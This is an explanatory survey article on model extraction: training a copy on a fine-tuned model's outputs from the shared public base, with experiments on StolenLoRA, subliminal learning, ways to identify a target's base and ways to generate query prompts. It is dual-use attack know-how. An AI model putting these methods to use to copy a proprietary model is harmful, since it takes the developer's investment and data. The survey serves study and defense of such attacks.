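# Reproducing a fine-tuned model's behavior by training a public base on its outputs

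## The target, the copy and what the attacker can see

Model extraction means building a working copy of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs, collecting its outputs and training a second model on the pairs. The attacker doesn't need to see the first model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many commercial language models are more exposed to this method than their owners might expect, because the company started with a public model, trained it further and kept only the result private. An attacker can download the same public model and then only has to copy what the company's training changed.

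One example is Tenet, a model for long legal tasks that Harvey, a legal software company in San Francisco, introduced in August 2026 in its *Tenet Research Preview*. Harvey built it with the research team of another company, Fireworks, on Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese startup Moonshot publishes. Tenet itself is proprietary, as The Next Web reported in *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey trained it on synthetic data, public legal data and data from human experts, according to ZenML's *Post-Training Open-Weight Models for Long-Horizon Legal Agent Tasks* (2026), and it completed nearly twice as many held-out legal tasks as plain Kimi K3. The training took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 processors, by the company's account in 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026), a Chinese news report. Harvey's rivals can get Kimi K3 as easily as Harvey did, so a copyist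 would be after what the training added to it.

The base model, or backbone, is the public starting point, and fine-tuning is the further training that specializes it. The fine-tuning delta is each of the fine-tuned model's weights minus the corresponding base weight. The target is the fine-tuned model, whose weights are secret, and the copy is the model that the attacker trains on the target's outputs. Security papers also call the copy a student, surrogate or substitute.

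A delta can have as many numbers as the model itself, but often it is far smaller. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + ABᵀ

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, the trained matrices A and B are each 4,096 by 16 and together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter is the collection of these pairs across a model's layers. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) treats the base, which can circulate openly, as a separate asset from the adapter, which is the product of the owner's data and the money spent on training.

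### The attack as an optimization problem

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, wrote the attack down for image classifiers, and their statement carries over to language models with little change. Let θ₀ stand for the base weights and Δ for the secret delta, so that the target's output on a prompt x is f(x; θ₀ + Δ). The attacker looks for a delta of their own, Δ′, that solves

minimize over Δ′:  E [ D( f(x; θ₀ + Δ), f(x; θ₀ + Δ′) ) ]

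Here D is a measure of how far apart two outputs are, and E averages it over the prompts the attacker cares about, such as questions on contract law. The secret Δ affects the expression only through the target's outputs, so nobody has to compare Δ′ with Δ.

Because both models contain the same θ₀, the copy matches the target exactly when Δ′ = Δ. This solution is available only if the attacker's delta can represent the target's (a rank-4 adapter cannot in general represent a rank-64 one). The search also starts close to the target, since at Δ′ = 0 the copy is the public base and differs from the target only by the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also consider the case where the attacker has to use a different base, and there may then be no delta that reproduces the target. How much a shared base helps in practice has to be measured.

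A language model gives a probability to every possible answer y, so D has to compare two probability distributions. A natural choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers that the target writes, of

log p_target(y | x) − log p_copy(y | x)

The first term does not involve the copy. To shrink the divergence, then, the attacker only has to raise the probability that the copy gives to answers the target actually wrote, and samples are enough to estimate that. With N prompts x₁ … x_N and one answer to each, the problem becomes

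maximize over Δ′:  Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ₀ + Δ′)

which is ordinary fine-tuning on a file of questions and answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, build the limit on N into their definition of the threat, as a query budget. Most of the practical difficulty lies between the average in the first formula and the sum in the last one. N is finite, and the prompts the attacker thought of may not be the ones that matter.

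### What the attacker can read

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict threat model, a list of what the attacker has and lacks, for its benchmark. The attacker may know the target's field of application or model family from public sources, and may send prompts and read the text that comes back. The attacker has no access to weights, gradients, internal states, token probabilities or private training data. If the provider alters its answers as a defense, the attacker never sees the unaltered versions and does not know the secret keys or detection thresholds. An attack has four stages: acquiring prompts, querying the target, training the copy and evaluating it.

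A further assumption is that the attacker knows the exact base. Harvey announced its base, but other firms may not. *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if the attacker guesses the right model, the provider's setup may differ slightly. The provider may run a compressed version or a later revision, or put hidden instructions (a system prompt) before every user's text. The paper's automatic test for such mismatches performed near chance, so an outsider cannot easily confirm the guess.

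Services also differ in how much information about each answer they release. Before writing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these logits determine how likely each token is to come next. Yao and colleagues rank interfaces by what they expose: the logits for all tokens, the scores of the top few, a single score for the whole answer, or the final text alone.

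An attacker who sees the target's logits can use logit distillation, which trains the copy to match the target's probabilities at every position. Each answer then also shows which words the target nearly chose, such as "responsible" where it wrote "liable". An attacker who sees only text must use sequence distillation, which trains the copy on the sampled answers as ordinary text. Both methods come from work on compressing large models into small ones. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Hinton and colleagues (2015) and Kim and Rush (2016).

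Early evidence is mixed on whether withholding the probabilities protects the target. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) needed up to 100 times more queries to copy some simple models when they could see only the predicted label. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) found little difference. Their copy of a sentiment classifier scored 91.4% with probabilities and 91.3% without, and their copy for a harder inference task scored 77.8% and 77.1%. The difference between the two papers probably comes from their methods. Tramèr and colleagues had been solving equations, which requires precise numbers, whereas Krishna and colleagues were fine-tuning a model already pretrained on English text.

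At the other extreme, some settings expose more than any public interface would. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined cryptographic protocols in which one party owns an adapter, another owns private data, and the two train the adapter together. Some of these protocols show the data owner the model's hidden representations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. From the vectors for just 32 samples, the data owner could fit an adapter that agreed with the secret one on 99.2% of test inputs. With logits alone, agreement reached about 94% once the data owner added public sentences as extra queries. The 94% is less alarming given that, on three of the four tasks, a model the data owner trained without the protocol already agreed with the target on up to 92.2% of inputs. The leak is clear on the fourth and hardest task, where this baseline reached at most 72.4% and the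 extracted adapters reached 82.9% to 93.0%.

Reasoning models write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before they answer. If a service displays the trace, every query returns a worked solution that the attacker can train on. If it hides the trace, the attacker gets only the conclusion, and the copy has to learn to reach it without being shown the steps. Showing the trace is a separate choice from showing probabilities, so a service can do either without the other.

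The attacker's goal matters as much as their view of the target. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local imitation, which copies the target on one task or domain, from broad imitation, which tries to copy it across everything it does. Broad imitation requires an extremely diverse set of prompts, and the copy must then generalize as the target does to all the prompts the attacker never sent. Local imitation is often enough for an attacker who wants to copy a secret adapter, because what the owner added was narrow.

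### Why secure hardware leaves the outputs open

If an adapter's owner rents computers from a cloud company, the operator could steal the adapter more directly by reading it out of memory. Li and colleagues built a service to guard against this using Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates a virtual machine from whoever runs the physical machine. The adapter is stored encrypted. The owner and the customer each check a signed hardware report of which software is running before the owner sends the decryption key and the customer sends the prompt. The base and adapter generate text inside the isolated machine, and only the answer leaves it.

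The checks caught tampered software before either party had released a secret, and the steady running time rose by about 1%. On 400 test dialogues, the protected service produced exactly the same tokens as an unprotected one. The protection therefore didn't reduce the quality of the text for customers or for someone using it to train a copy. Li and colleagues state that "black-box model extraction through legitimate outputs" is outside their threat model.

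The exclusion is normal for the field. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) explains that secure hardware is meant to downgrade attacks from white-box, where the thief reads the weights, to black-box, where the thief can only query the model. It is not meant to stop all leakage through the answers. The downgrade is still useful. In the paper's experiments on neural networks running on users' own devices, stealing was 4.24 times as accurate with the whole model exposed as with predicted labels alone. However, the attacker's query budget was less than 1% of the training data, and more queries would presumably narrow the gap.

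Hiding the weights does not hide the behavior. Xie and colleagues found the same when the protection was cryptography instead of hardware. Their extraction attack left the protocols' security proofs intact because it used values that the proofs allow to be revealed. Their remedy is to reveal nothing that depends on the adapter, which is possible during training. A service that sells answers cannot do this, because customers are paying for answers that depend on the adapter. Any remaining protection has to come from changing, limiting or monitoring the outputs.

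### Copying behavior and recovering weights

None of this gives the attacker the owner's adapter. Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks that reverse-engineer a model's weights from attacks that replicate its behavior, and consider complete recovery of the weights impractical for models with billions of them. For LoRA there is an algebraic obstacle too, which Yao and colleagues spell out. Take any invertible r × r matrix R, where r is the rank. Then

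ABᵀ = (AR)(BR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

so endlessly many pairs of matrices produce the same delta, and no quantity of outputs can single out the pair that the owner trained. Different deltas may also give the same answers on every prompt anyone has tried.

A copy can learn its target's task without matching the target on every input. Krishna and colleagues copied a question-answering model, and the copy kept 95% of the original's accuracy on real questions. On nonsense questions like those they had used as queries, the overlap between the two models' answers was only 59.2 out of 100. This difference hardly matters to a competitor who wants a good legal assistant, but it matters more when someone assumes that a copy must match its target everywhere.

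Knowing some details of the target's adapter doesn't help much either. When a service returned probabilities, Yao and colleagues could often infer the adapter's type and sometimes its approximate rank. The copies they trained to fit the inferred structure reached an accuracy of 0.356. Plain distillation followed by conversion into an adapter reached 0.517, though it took more than four times as much training.

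### From classifiers to chat models

Model extraction predates chatbots. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues used between 650 and 4,013 queries to copy classifiers they had set up on Amazon's and BigML's commercial platforms, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Some of these models were so simple that copying their behavior also recovered their weights. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknown parameters, and d + 1 random queries give enough equations to solve for them. Krishna and colleagues extended the attack to language models, using random strings of words as queries, and their most expensive attack cost about $500. Their target and their copy both started from BERT, a public model from Google, which makes their work the closest precursor to attacks on secret adapters. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace,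 Stern and Song (2020) then imitated the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran from their text output alone. On English to German, their copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, the standard 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, open models trained to imitate OpenAI's proprietary ones, followed in 2023. Zhao and colleagues report continuing allegations, some contested, that AI developers have since used extraction to build rivals to the leading commercial models.

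With a target like Tenet, only the fine-tuning is secret. ChatGPT's base model and fine-tuning data were both proprietary, so the chat models that imitated it in 2023 had to start from a weaker base. Gudibande and colleagues attribute most of the gap between those imitators and ChatGPT to the weaker base.

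## What a shared base model adds to the copy

A copy that starts from the target's own base already has most of the target's knowledge before training begins, from English grammar to the usual layout of a contract. It also has nearly the same internal features, which are the patterns of numbers a network computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Two models trained separately on English may both have a pattern for legal liability, but the numbers will differ, so a delta that works on one model would only add noise to the other.

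A rough calculation shows what the attacker saves. Suppose the delta Δ is small, and let J(x) hold the derivatives of the model's output scores on a prompt x with respect to its weights, taken at the base θ₀. The target's output is then about f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ. A copy on the same base with its own delta Δ′ differs from the target by about

J(x)(Δ − Δ′)

because the base's output appears in both models and cancels. If the attacker uses another base, with output g(x) and derivatives K(x), the difference is about

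f(x; θ₀) − g(x) + J(x)Δ − K(x)Δ′

Δ′ now has to account for every difference between two public models as well as the fine-tuning, and the attacker has to use queries on both.

### Image classifiers copied with the right and the wrong base

Wang and colleagues compared attackers who used the target's own base model with attackers who used a different one. They built the target image classifiers from a single vision transformer, already pre-trained on a large photograph collection, ImageNet-21k. They added a rank-4 adapter for each of five tasks, such as telling 200 species of bird apart (the CUBS200 dataset). The attacker had 10,000 queries and also used a rank-4 adapter. The attacker's base was either the same transformer or another of the same size, pre-trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k by filling in hidden parts of pictures.

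One of the attacks the paper tests, KnockoffNets, is a standard method that queries the target with existing photographs, here from a collection of three million. The paper's own method, StolenLoRA, uses generated images. A language model writes descriptions of each class the target recognizes, and an image generator turns them into pictures. In the fuller version, the partly trained copy then classifies each picture, and the attacker queries the target only when the copy disagrees with the intended class or has low confidence. The table shows percent accuracy on real test images, with the fuller version of StolenLoRA.

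| Task | Target | KnockoffNets, same base | KnockoffNets, other base | StolenLoRA, same base | StolenLoRA, other base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 (birds) | 88.09 | 70.95 | 6.77 | 73.23 | 50.14 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 94.47 | 85.69 | 41.34 | 89.30 | 65.01 |
| Indoor67 (rooms) | 85.52 | 79.18 | 41.79 | 82.61 | 65.07 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 91.07 | 82.53 | 14.47 | 80.57 | 44.53 |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 98.66 | 76.24 | 14.16 | 87.46 | 61.16 |

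With the same base, the choice of attack matters little. KnockoffNets comes within 4 points of StolenLoRA on four of the five tasks and beats it on one. With the other base, StolenLoRA is 23 to 47 points better, though its own scores are 18 to 36 points lower than with the same base. KnockoffNets drops by 37 to 68 points. A simpler version of StolenLoRA, which sends its pictures without selecting among them, reached 75.35% on birds with the same base, slightly more than the full version.

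The paper's abstract gives a success rate (the copy's accuracy divided by the target's) of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios". However, the 96.60% is for Indoor67 when the copy and the target had the same base (82.61 divided by 85.52). With the other base, the best success rate on any task was 76.09%.

The effect of a mismatch is also hard to judge from the table. The second base had learned from fewer pictures and by a different method, so it may be a worse starting point for recognizing birds, whichever model is the teacher. Some of the 23 points that StolenLoRA lost on CUBS200 probably reflect this weakness rather than the mismatch. A cleaner test would use two bases that do equally well when trained directly on the real data.

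Wang and colleagues did train the second base on a target's real training data, but to see whether a nearly perfect copy would still differ from the target away from the task. They found that the two models' predictions were closer on the target's own kind of test image than on general web pictures. They attributed this to the difference in bases, which is plausible, although the test had no same-base copy for comparison.

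The shared base also helped the copy withstand a defense. Wang and colleagues trained two adapters to be accurate but disagree with each other as much as possible, and answered each query with one chosen at random. On birds, KnockoffNets with the same base fell from 70.90% to 20.78%. The fuller version of StolenLoRA lost 9.63 points with the same base and 14.34 with the other.

### Subliminal learning

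These numbers come from classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of answers, so they don't carry over directly to language models, which can write anything. For language models, much of the evidence about shared bases comes from an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love, for example, owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often names the owl. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They found it when the teacher and student came from the same base, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

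In these experiments, the teacher corresponds to the model an attacker would target, and the student to the attacker's copy. The training data contains nothing about owls, so what the student acquires depends heavily on how it resembles the teacher. The effect is therefore a sensitive test of what a shared base contributes, apart from what the attacker's prompts would teach.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, give an argument for why a shared starting point should have this effect. In its simplest form, the teacher and student both begin at θ₀ and each takes one small training step. The teacher trains on a task example x. If s holds the slopes of its loss with respect to its outputs on x, and a is the step size, its weights move by

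Δ = −a J(x)ᵀ s

The student never sees x. It gets an unrelated input u and trains to match the teacher's output there. Since the student is still at θ₀, the gap between the two outputs is about J(u)Δ, and one step of size b to shrink the squared gap moves the student's weights by

b J(u)ᵀ J(u) Δ

The same weights also affect the student's output on x. Multiplying by J(x) and substituting for Δ, that output changes by

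−ab M Mᵀ s,  where M = J(x) J(u)ᵀ

To first order, the student's loss on x therefore changes by −ab sᵀM Mᵀs, which is −ab times the squared length of Mᵀs. A squared length can't be negative, so the student's loss on the teacher's task falls or stays the same, even though the student was trained on neither the task nor its labels. M measures how much the weights that matter for u also matter for x. If there is no overlap, the loss doesn't change to first order.

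The proof relies on multiplying M by its transpose Mᵀ, which is possible only because both models have the same derivatives at the start. If the models start from different points, the student's derivatives multiply the teacher's instead. That product has no fixed sign, so the student may get worse at the task as easily as better.

Real training takes many steps. For this case, Li and colleagues split the student's change into one part that keeps the helpful form and two parts that do not, which come from drifting derivatives and from other training examples. They assume these two parts are noise that averages out, and a small experiment supports this assumption. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that had no role in the task. A student trained only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise then classified 75.16% of real digits correctly.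 A student with different initial weights classified 9.52% correctly, which is about chance. Accuracy was also at chance (8.37%) when they froze the layers that the two sets of outputs share, so the effect passed through those layers.

Their language-model test used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. The model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of answers before training and in 91.1% after training on the outputs of a teacher that favored cats. In a separate comparison, the rate was 90.8% when the teacher had answered number prompts and only 34.3% when it had answered medical questions. An attacker who questions a target model on one professional subject would presumably copy less of its unrelated habits than the number experiments suggest.

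Skills can pass from teacher to student in the same way as trivial traits like a favorite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. They then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions and removed everything to do with counting or spelling. A student on the same base, trained on what remained, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while a control student trained on the plain base's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When teacher and student both used adapters on the attention layers only, the student reached 59.8%.

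Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, a model from another family, scored 9.5% after training on the first teacher's answers, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron can learn the skill, since direct training on counting questions raised its score to 80.9%, but it didn't learn it from the teacher's answers about other things.

### How much of the base has to match

Models with the same base share their initial random weights, their pretraining text, the order of that text, and the design of the network. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separates these factors using Pythia, a family of small open models. Variants of Pythia's 160-million-parameter model share the design and the text but differ in the initial weights, the order of the text, or both.

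They trained thousands of students on number sequences and compared each one's probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal with that of control students, whose teacher had no such preference. They counted the students that scored above every control and, for those students only, calculated the gain in probability over the matching control.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
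|---|---|---|
| The finished base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four rows are well above chance, so a shared base is not strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far larger. The medians understate the difference because they leave out the 81% of runs in the bottom row that failed to beat every control.

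"Initialization" has two meanings here. In Li and colleagues' argument, it means the point where fine-tuning starts, which is the finished base. In the table, it means the random weights before pre-training, and two models that share those weights differ greatly by the end of pre-training. Only the top row therefore meets the conditions of the argument. The family resemblance in the second row does not hold everywhere. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo models of about a billion parameters, sharing the finished base again gave by far the best results (86% of runs, with a median gain of 9.6 points). Sharing only the initial weights gave 37% and 2.1 points, no better than sharing neither the weights nor the training text (37% and 2.5 points).

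The advantage of the shared base also depends on the student seeing only text. In a second set of experiments, the student wrote the training text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Preferences then passed between models in 26 of the 30 pairs with different bases, and teachers with the student's own base had no consistent lead. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher with a different base passed on more than the one with the same base.

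The probabilities explain this apparent contradiction. Even when the text never mentions a bear, a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and a student of any family can learn that. When Tang and colleagues limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply. Removing the names eliminated almost all transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one. An attacker who can read only text is in the situation the table covers, where the base matters most.

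Larger chat models show the same gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that favored cats write one million number sequences, then trained two students on them. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the adapter settings. The student built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named it in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but runs on 200,000 sequences showed the same gap.

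Llama may also be a poor student regardless of its teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no subliminal learning with Llama 3.1, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found some. The experiment by Feng and colleagues would be more informative with a third student, a Llama taught by a Llama.

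More training data can partly make up for a student and teacher coming from different model families. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a Qwen teacher that it was a particular model, such as Claude or Mistral. They then trained students built on Google's Gemma on the teacher's off-topic output, with all such names removed. For each of five identities, the Gemma student came to rank the teacher's assigned name first, which took between 20,000 and 100,000 examples. Animal and plant preferences also transferred from Qwen to Gemma and grew with the amount of data, but they were weaker and noisier than within one family.

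### What the student learns from the numbers

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes a model's behavior in one direction when added to its internal activations. They ran the teacher with and without the instruction to love cats and took the average difference in activations as the vector. The teacher's number lists no longer passed on the preference when they removed this vector but kept the instruction, and did pass it on when they added the vector without the instruction. Training on the lists shifted the student's activations in much the same direction, and undoing the shift removed more than half of the preference.

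This would explain why the base matters. Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it favors, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but not the change in numbers. For a student with the same weights, an easy way to reproduce that change is to acquire the vector, which also makes the student talk about cats. Another model would have no such shortcut. Consistent with this, vectors taken from Qwen made Qwen better at predicting its own number lists, while OLMo's vectors for the same traits made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

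The account fits simple preferences better than skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, between the scores of their two students. On strings with more than ten occurrences of the letter, which were in neither the vector's nor the teacher's training data, the vector got nothing right and the better student got 11.1%. The same pattern appeared with an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have seen in pre-training. On familiar inputs, the vector explained 39% of the variation and the student 38%. On inputs halfway between the familiar ones, the vector dropped to 11% and the student to 29%. The students had learned more from the teacher than one vector could capture.

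In some models, much of the signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues recorded these frequencies for a biased Pythia teacher, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. This removed the original order and any connection to the prompts, but the new lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer between identical Pythia models. In OLMo, they produced only 5 to 36%.

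The role of the training method is also disputed. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks (rank 8 for cats, rank 64 for eagles), weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning. They also reported that the effect requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and does not occur with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights.

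Feng and colleagues have largely overturned these restrictions. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned for each rank, the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared and the smallest adapters transferred the most. After training on 25,800 sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Plain SGD transferred it with 100,000 different examples, but not with 10,000 examples repeated for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia using full fine-tuning and plain SGD together. So neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary, but both make the effect appear with far less data.

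Training a small adapter on the shared base is convenient for someone copying a secret adapter, because it takes the least compute and also transfers the target's unrelated traits most readily.

A copy may inherit traits that don't show in every test. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt identifying the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's usual system prompt, it did so in only 0.9%, less often than before training. Anyone who tests a copy under different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss inherited traits.

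### Finding out which base a target uses

The attacker gets these benefits only by starting from the same base as the developer. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the simplest approach is to ask the model. A base's name can survive fine-tuning, and many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favorite animal. But a system prompt can make a model give any name, and names spread through training data. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, a Gemma student learned from a Qwen model that had been instructed to call itself GPT. The student then ranked GPT first as its own identity, although GPT was neither its base nor its teacher.

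Fingerprinting tools, such as LLMmap by Pasquini and colleagues (2025), identify a model by the character of its answers and not just the name it gives. Customized models are hard for these tools to identify because fine-tuning and hidden instructions both change the answers. Close variants are even harder to tell apart, and the automatic mismatch test by Yao and colleagues did little better than chance. Published records can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia variants released as having different initial weights actually had the same ones, and had to train replacements.

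An attacker could also test a guess by training trial copies on several candidate bases and comparing how well each predicts answers held back from training. The true base should have a head start, but it's uncertain how decisive the test would be. In the Pythia results, the median gain was 35.3 points for the same model and 0.8 for an unrelated one, but the largest gain between unrelated models was 61.1, so a strong result doesn't prove a match. A weak result doesn't rule a base out either, because some Pythia checkpoints (snapshots saved during pre-training) were good teachers but poor students, and the correct base may be a poor student too. Candidates also differ in general ability, as StolenLoRA's second base illustrates, so a more capable wrong base might outperform the true one.

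An attacker who starts from a slightly older revision of the right base model probably keeps much of the advantage of a shared base, and should do better than one who starts from a different model family. Preferences passed readily between late checkpoints of the same Pythia model. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo-3 helped predict each other's output.

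When the copy's base comes from a different model family than the target's, the loss depends on what the attacker wants to copy. StolenLoRA's copies lost 18 to 36 points on the task the attacker queried about, though part of that loss came from using a weaker base. Traits unrelated to the queries suffer most, as in the Llama student's result of a few percent. Much less is lost when the attacker can ask about a skill directly. Nemotron learned nothing about counting letters from Qwen's answers to other questions, but it learned to count well when trained on counting questions with correct answers.

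## Where the prompts come from

A target's owner usually fine-tunes it on prompts that nobody outside the company has seen, so an attacker has to find or invent others. Training then fits the copy to the target only on those prompts, as the formal statement of the attack by Zhao and colleagues makes explicit. What the attacker would like to make small is the average gap over the requests that real customers send,

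Σ p(x) D(x)

where p(x) is the share of customers' requests that take the form x, and D(x) is the gap between the target's answer and the copy's. Training works on Σ q(x) D(x) instead, where q(x) is the share of x among the attacker's prompts. If customers send a kind of request that the attacker never sent, the copy gets it right only when a lesson from other prompts happens to carry over. The coverage of a set of prompts is the share of customers' requests that resemble something in it.

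If the prompts don't cover some kind of request, a copy that shares the target's base answers it roughly as the public base would have, perhaps in the target's tone. The answer reads well but lacks whatever the owner taught the target about that kind of request, and a casual tester could easily miss this.

The prompts easiest for an outsider to think of may be the least useful. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on extracting private training data, starts from the hypothesis that a model without the private fine-tuning can predict common questions fairly well but predicts specialized instructions from the private data less well.

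### Public datasets and logged conversations

An attacker can reuse existing questions. Liu and colleagues built a pool of prompts for their benchmark of extraction attacks from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of people's conversations with chatbots, and 11 public datasets of math, science, general knowledge and common-sense questions. They discarded the published answers. Four of the six attacks in the benchmark send prompts from this pool unchanged. Model Leeching wraps them in templates, and QEDKS generates its own prompts from a few seed questions.

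If someone has published a dataset from the target's field, it covers the field's standard tasks but rarely matches how a product's customers write. Logs such as WildChat and ShareGPT contain real requests, with their vagueness and missing details, but people typed most of them into general-purpose chatbots, so the attacker has to search for the few that involve specialist work.

The image experiments by Wang and colleagues give some idea of how much that search helps. E³, another attack they tested, drew on the same photograph collection as KnockoffNets but chose the pictures whose captions were closest to the names of the target's classes. When the copy started from the same base as the target, this made little difference on birds (71.94% accuracy against 70.95% for KnockoffNets), and E³ did slightly worse on dishes. When the copy started from a different base, E³ scored 17.55% against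 6.77% on birds and 40.58% against 14.47% on dishes.

An attacker with the right base could apparently copy the bird classifier using irrelevant pictures. This may not work for text. The classifier returned a probability for every class, so even a photograph of a street gave some information about all 200 bird species, but a legal model's answer to a cooking question would mostly show how the public base answers cooking questions.

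### The 2023 study of code abilities

The wording around a question can matter as much as its topic. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) sent OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a few thousand prompts per task from public programming datasets. They trained two small public models, CodeT5 and CodeBERT, on the answers and tested these copies on different datasets.

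They asked each question alone, after a few worked examples, and with an added request to think step by step. The table gives CodeT5's scores out of 100 for similarity to the reference answers. The scores are BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU for code, which also compares program structure.

| Task | Question alone | With worked examples | Step by step | Target's own best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
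| Writing code from a description | 23.39 | 23.67 | 24.84 | 27.51 |
| Translating Java into C# | 36.31 | 72.19 | 34.64 | 69.15 |
| Summarizing code in a sentence | 10.95 | 17.72 | 12.25 | 12.90 |

Worked examples doubled the score on translation and barely changed it on writing code. The step-by-step request gave the best score only on writing code. To find out why, the team read 150 responses to this request for each task. Only 7 of the summarization responses and 13 of the code-writing responses contained any meaningful reasoning.

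The copy beat the target on two tasks, partly because of how answers were scored. For one function, the reference summary was "Patch a resource", and the target wrote a full sentence about checking access and updating data, which is arguably more informative but scores badly. Worked examples show the target what form of answer to give, which probably explains some of their benefit. On summarization, a CodeT5 trained on the public dataset's own answers scored 17.25, so training on the target's answers instead added less than half a point.

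Much of this is out of date. Text-davinci-003 was a general model that needed examples of the kind of answer the user wanted. A customized product already has its own way of answering, which is part of what the attacker wants to copy, and adding examples could produce answers that customers never get. Reasoning models now work step by step without being asked. The base models are larger too. CodeT5 had 220 million parameters, while the smallest copy in the 2026 medical experiments described next had about 2 billion. Attackers also no longer need to find a suitable dataset, since a language model can write the prompts.

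### Prompts written by a model

One approach starts from a few seed questions and has a model produce more. According to *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the prompts usually become less diverse as the set grows.

In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) try to organize this growth. Their method records each question as an object, a facet of that object, an optional condition and the information requested. The target, GPT-4.1, answers the question and, in the same reply, proposes more questions, which may move to a new object or facet or change the condition. A scheduler rotates among the seeds so that no single seed uses up the budget. Questions that started with the treatment of acute appendicitis moved on to patients with a penicillin allergy, then to patients also allergic to fluoroquinolones.

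Training on about 500 questions and answers raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three medical tests from 45.16% to 48.86%. A simpler version of the method that tracked only objects and facets reached 47.69%, although it covered more objects (231 against 147) and produced far fewer near-duplicates (8.5% of questions against 30.8%). Exploring a topic's special cases seems to have helped more than covering many topics, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

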